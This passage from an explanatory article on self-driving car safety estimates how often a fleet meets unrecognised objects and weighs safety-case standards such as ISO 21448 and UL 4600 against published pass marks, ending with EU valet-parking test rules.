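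This gives a rough measure of how much remains unknown. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars passes two million objects a day. About 80 of those would be of a new type, and if 2% of the 80 are in a car's path, the fleet would meet 1.6 such objects a day. If the cars have passed the test with 300 held-out objects, they should hit no more than 1% of the new objects in their path, or about one every two months. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the objects are and how fast the cars are going.

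The estimate assumes that the fleet will keep meeting the same mix of objects, so it fails when the fleet moves to a new country or the first snow falls. The count also depends on how people group objects. A company that groups chairs, sofas and wardrobes as "furniture" will have fewer types seen only once, and so a lower estimate, than one that lists them separately. Objects that the cars never detected are missing from the record, so engineers should search samples of the raw data for them. Chance alone could easily raise or lower a count of 40 by a quarter.

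### The missing pass mark

Critics object that standards like ISO 21448 and UL 4600 describe a process but set no pass mark, so a company can follow every step, choose a lenient limit and declare its car safe. Regulators have largely taken the same approach as the standards. The European Commission lets manufacturers define the acceptance criteria but requires them to take into account available accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. According to UNECE, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

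Defenders of safety cases reply that a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. If regulators published a list of 50 strange objects, makers would train their cars on those 50, and the test would stop measuring how the cars handle unknown ones. A single required detection distance would also suit some vehicles badly, since a slow shuttle needs a much shorter one than a motorway lorry. Makers can adapt a safety case to each vehicle, and an assessor can reject a weak case.

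That is a good argument against publishing a list of objects, but a much weaker one against publishing limits on collisions, response times and false alarms, because a regulator can announce the limits and keep the objects secret. The limits can also vary with speed, as stopping distances do. Without published limits, an assessor who thinks a maker's target is too lenient has little basis for challenging it.

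The EU's new rules for valet parking partly address unrecognised objects. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Testers place an object in a parking space, behind a curve, and at the top and bottom of ramps, and the car has to stop for it. But according to the European Commission, the object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies that size.
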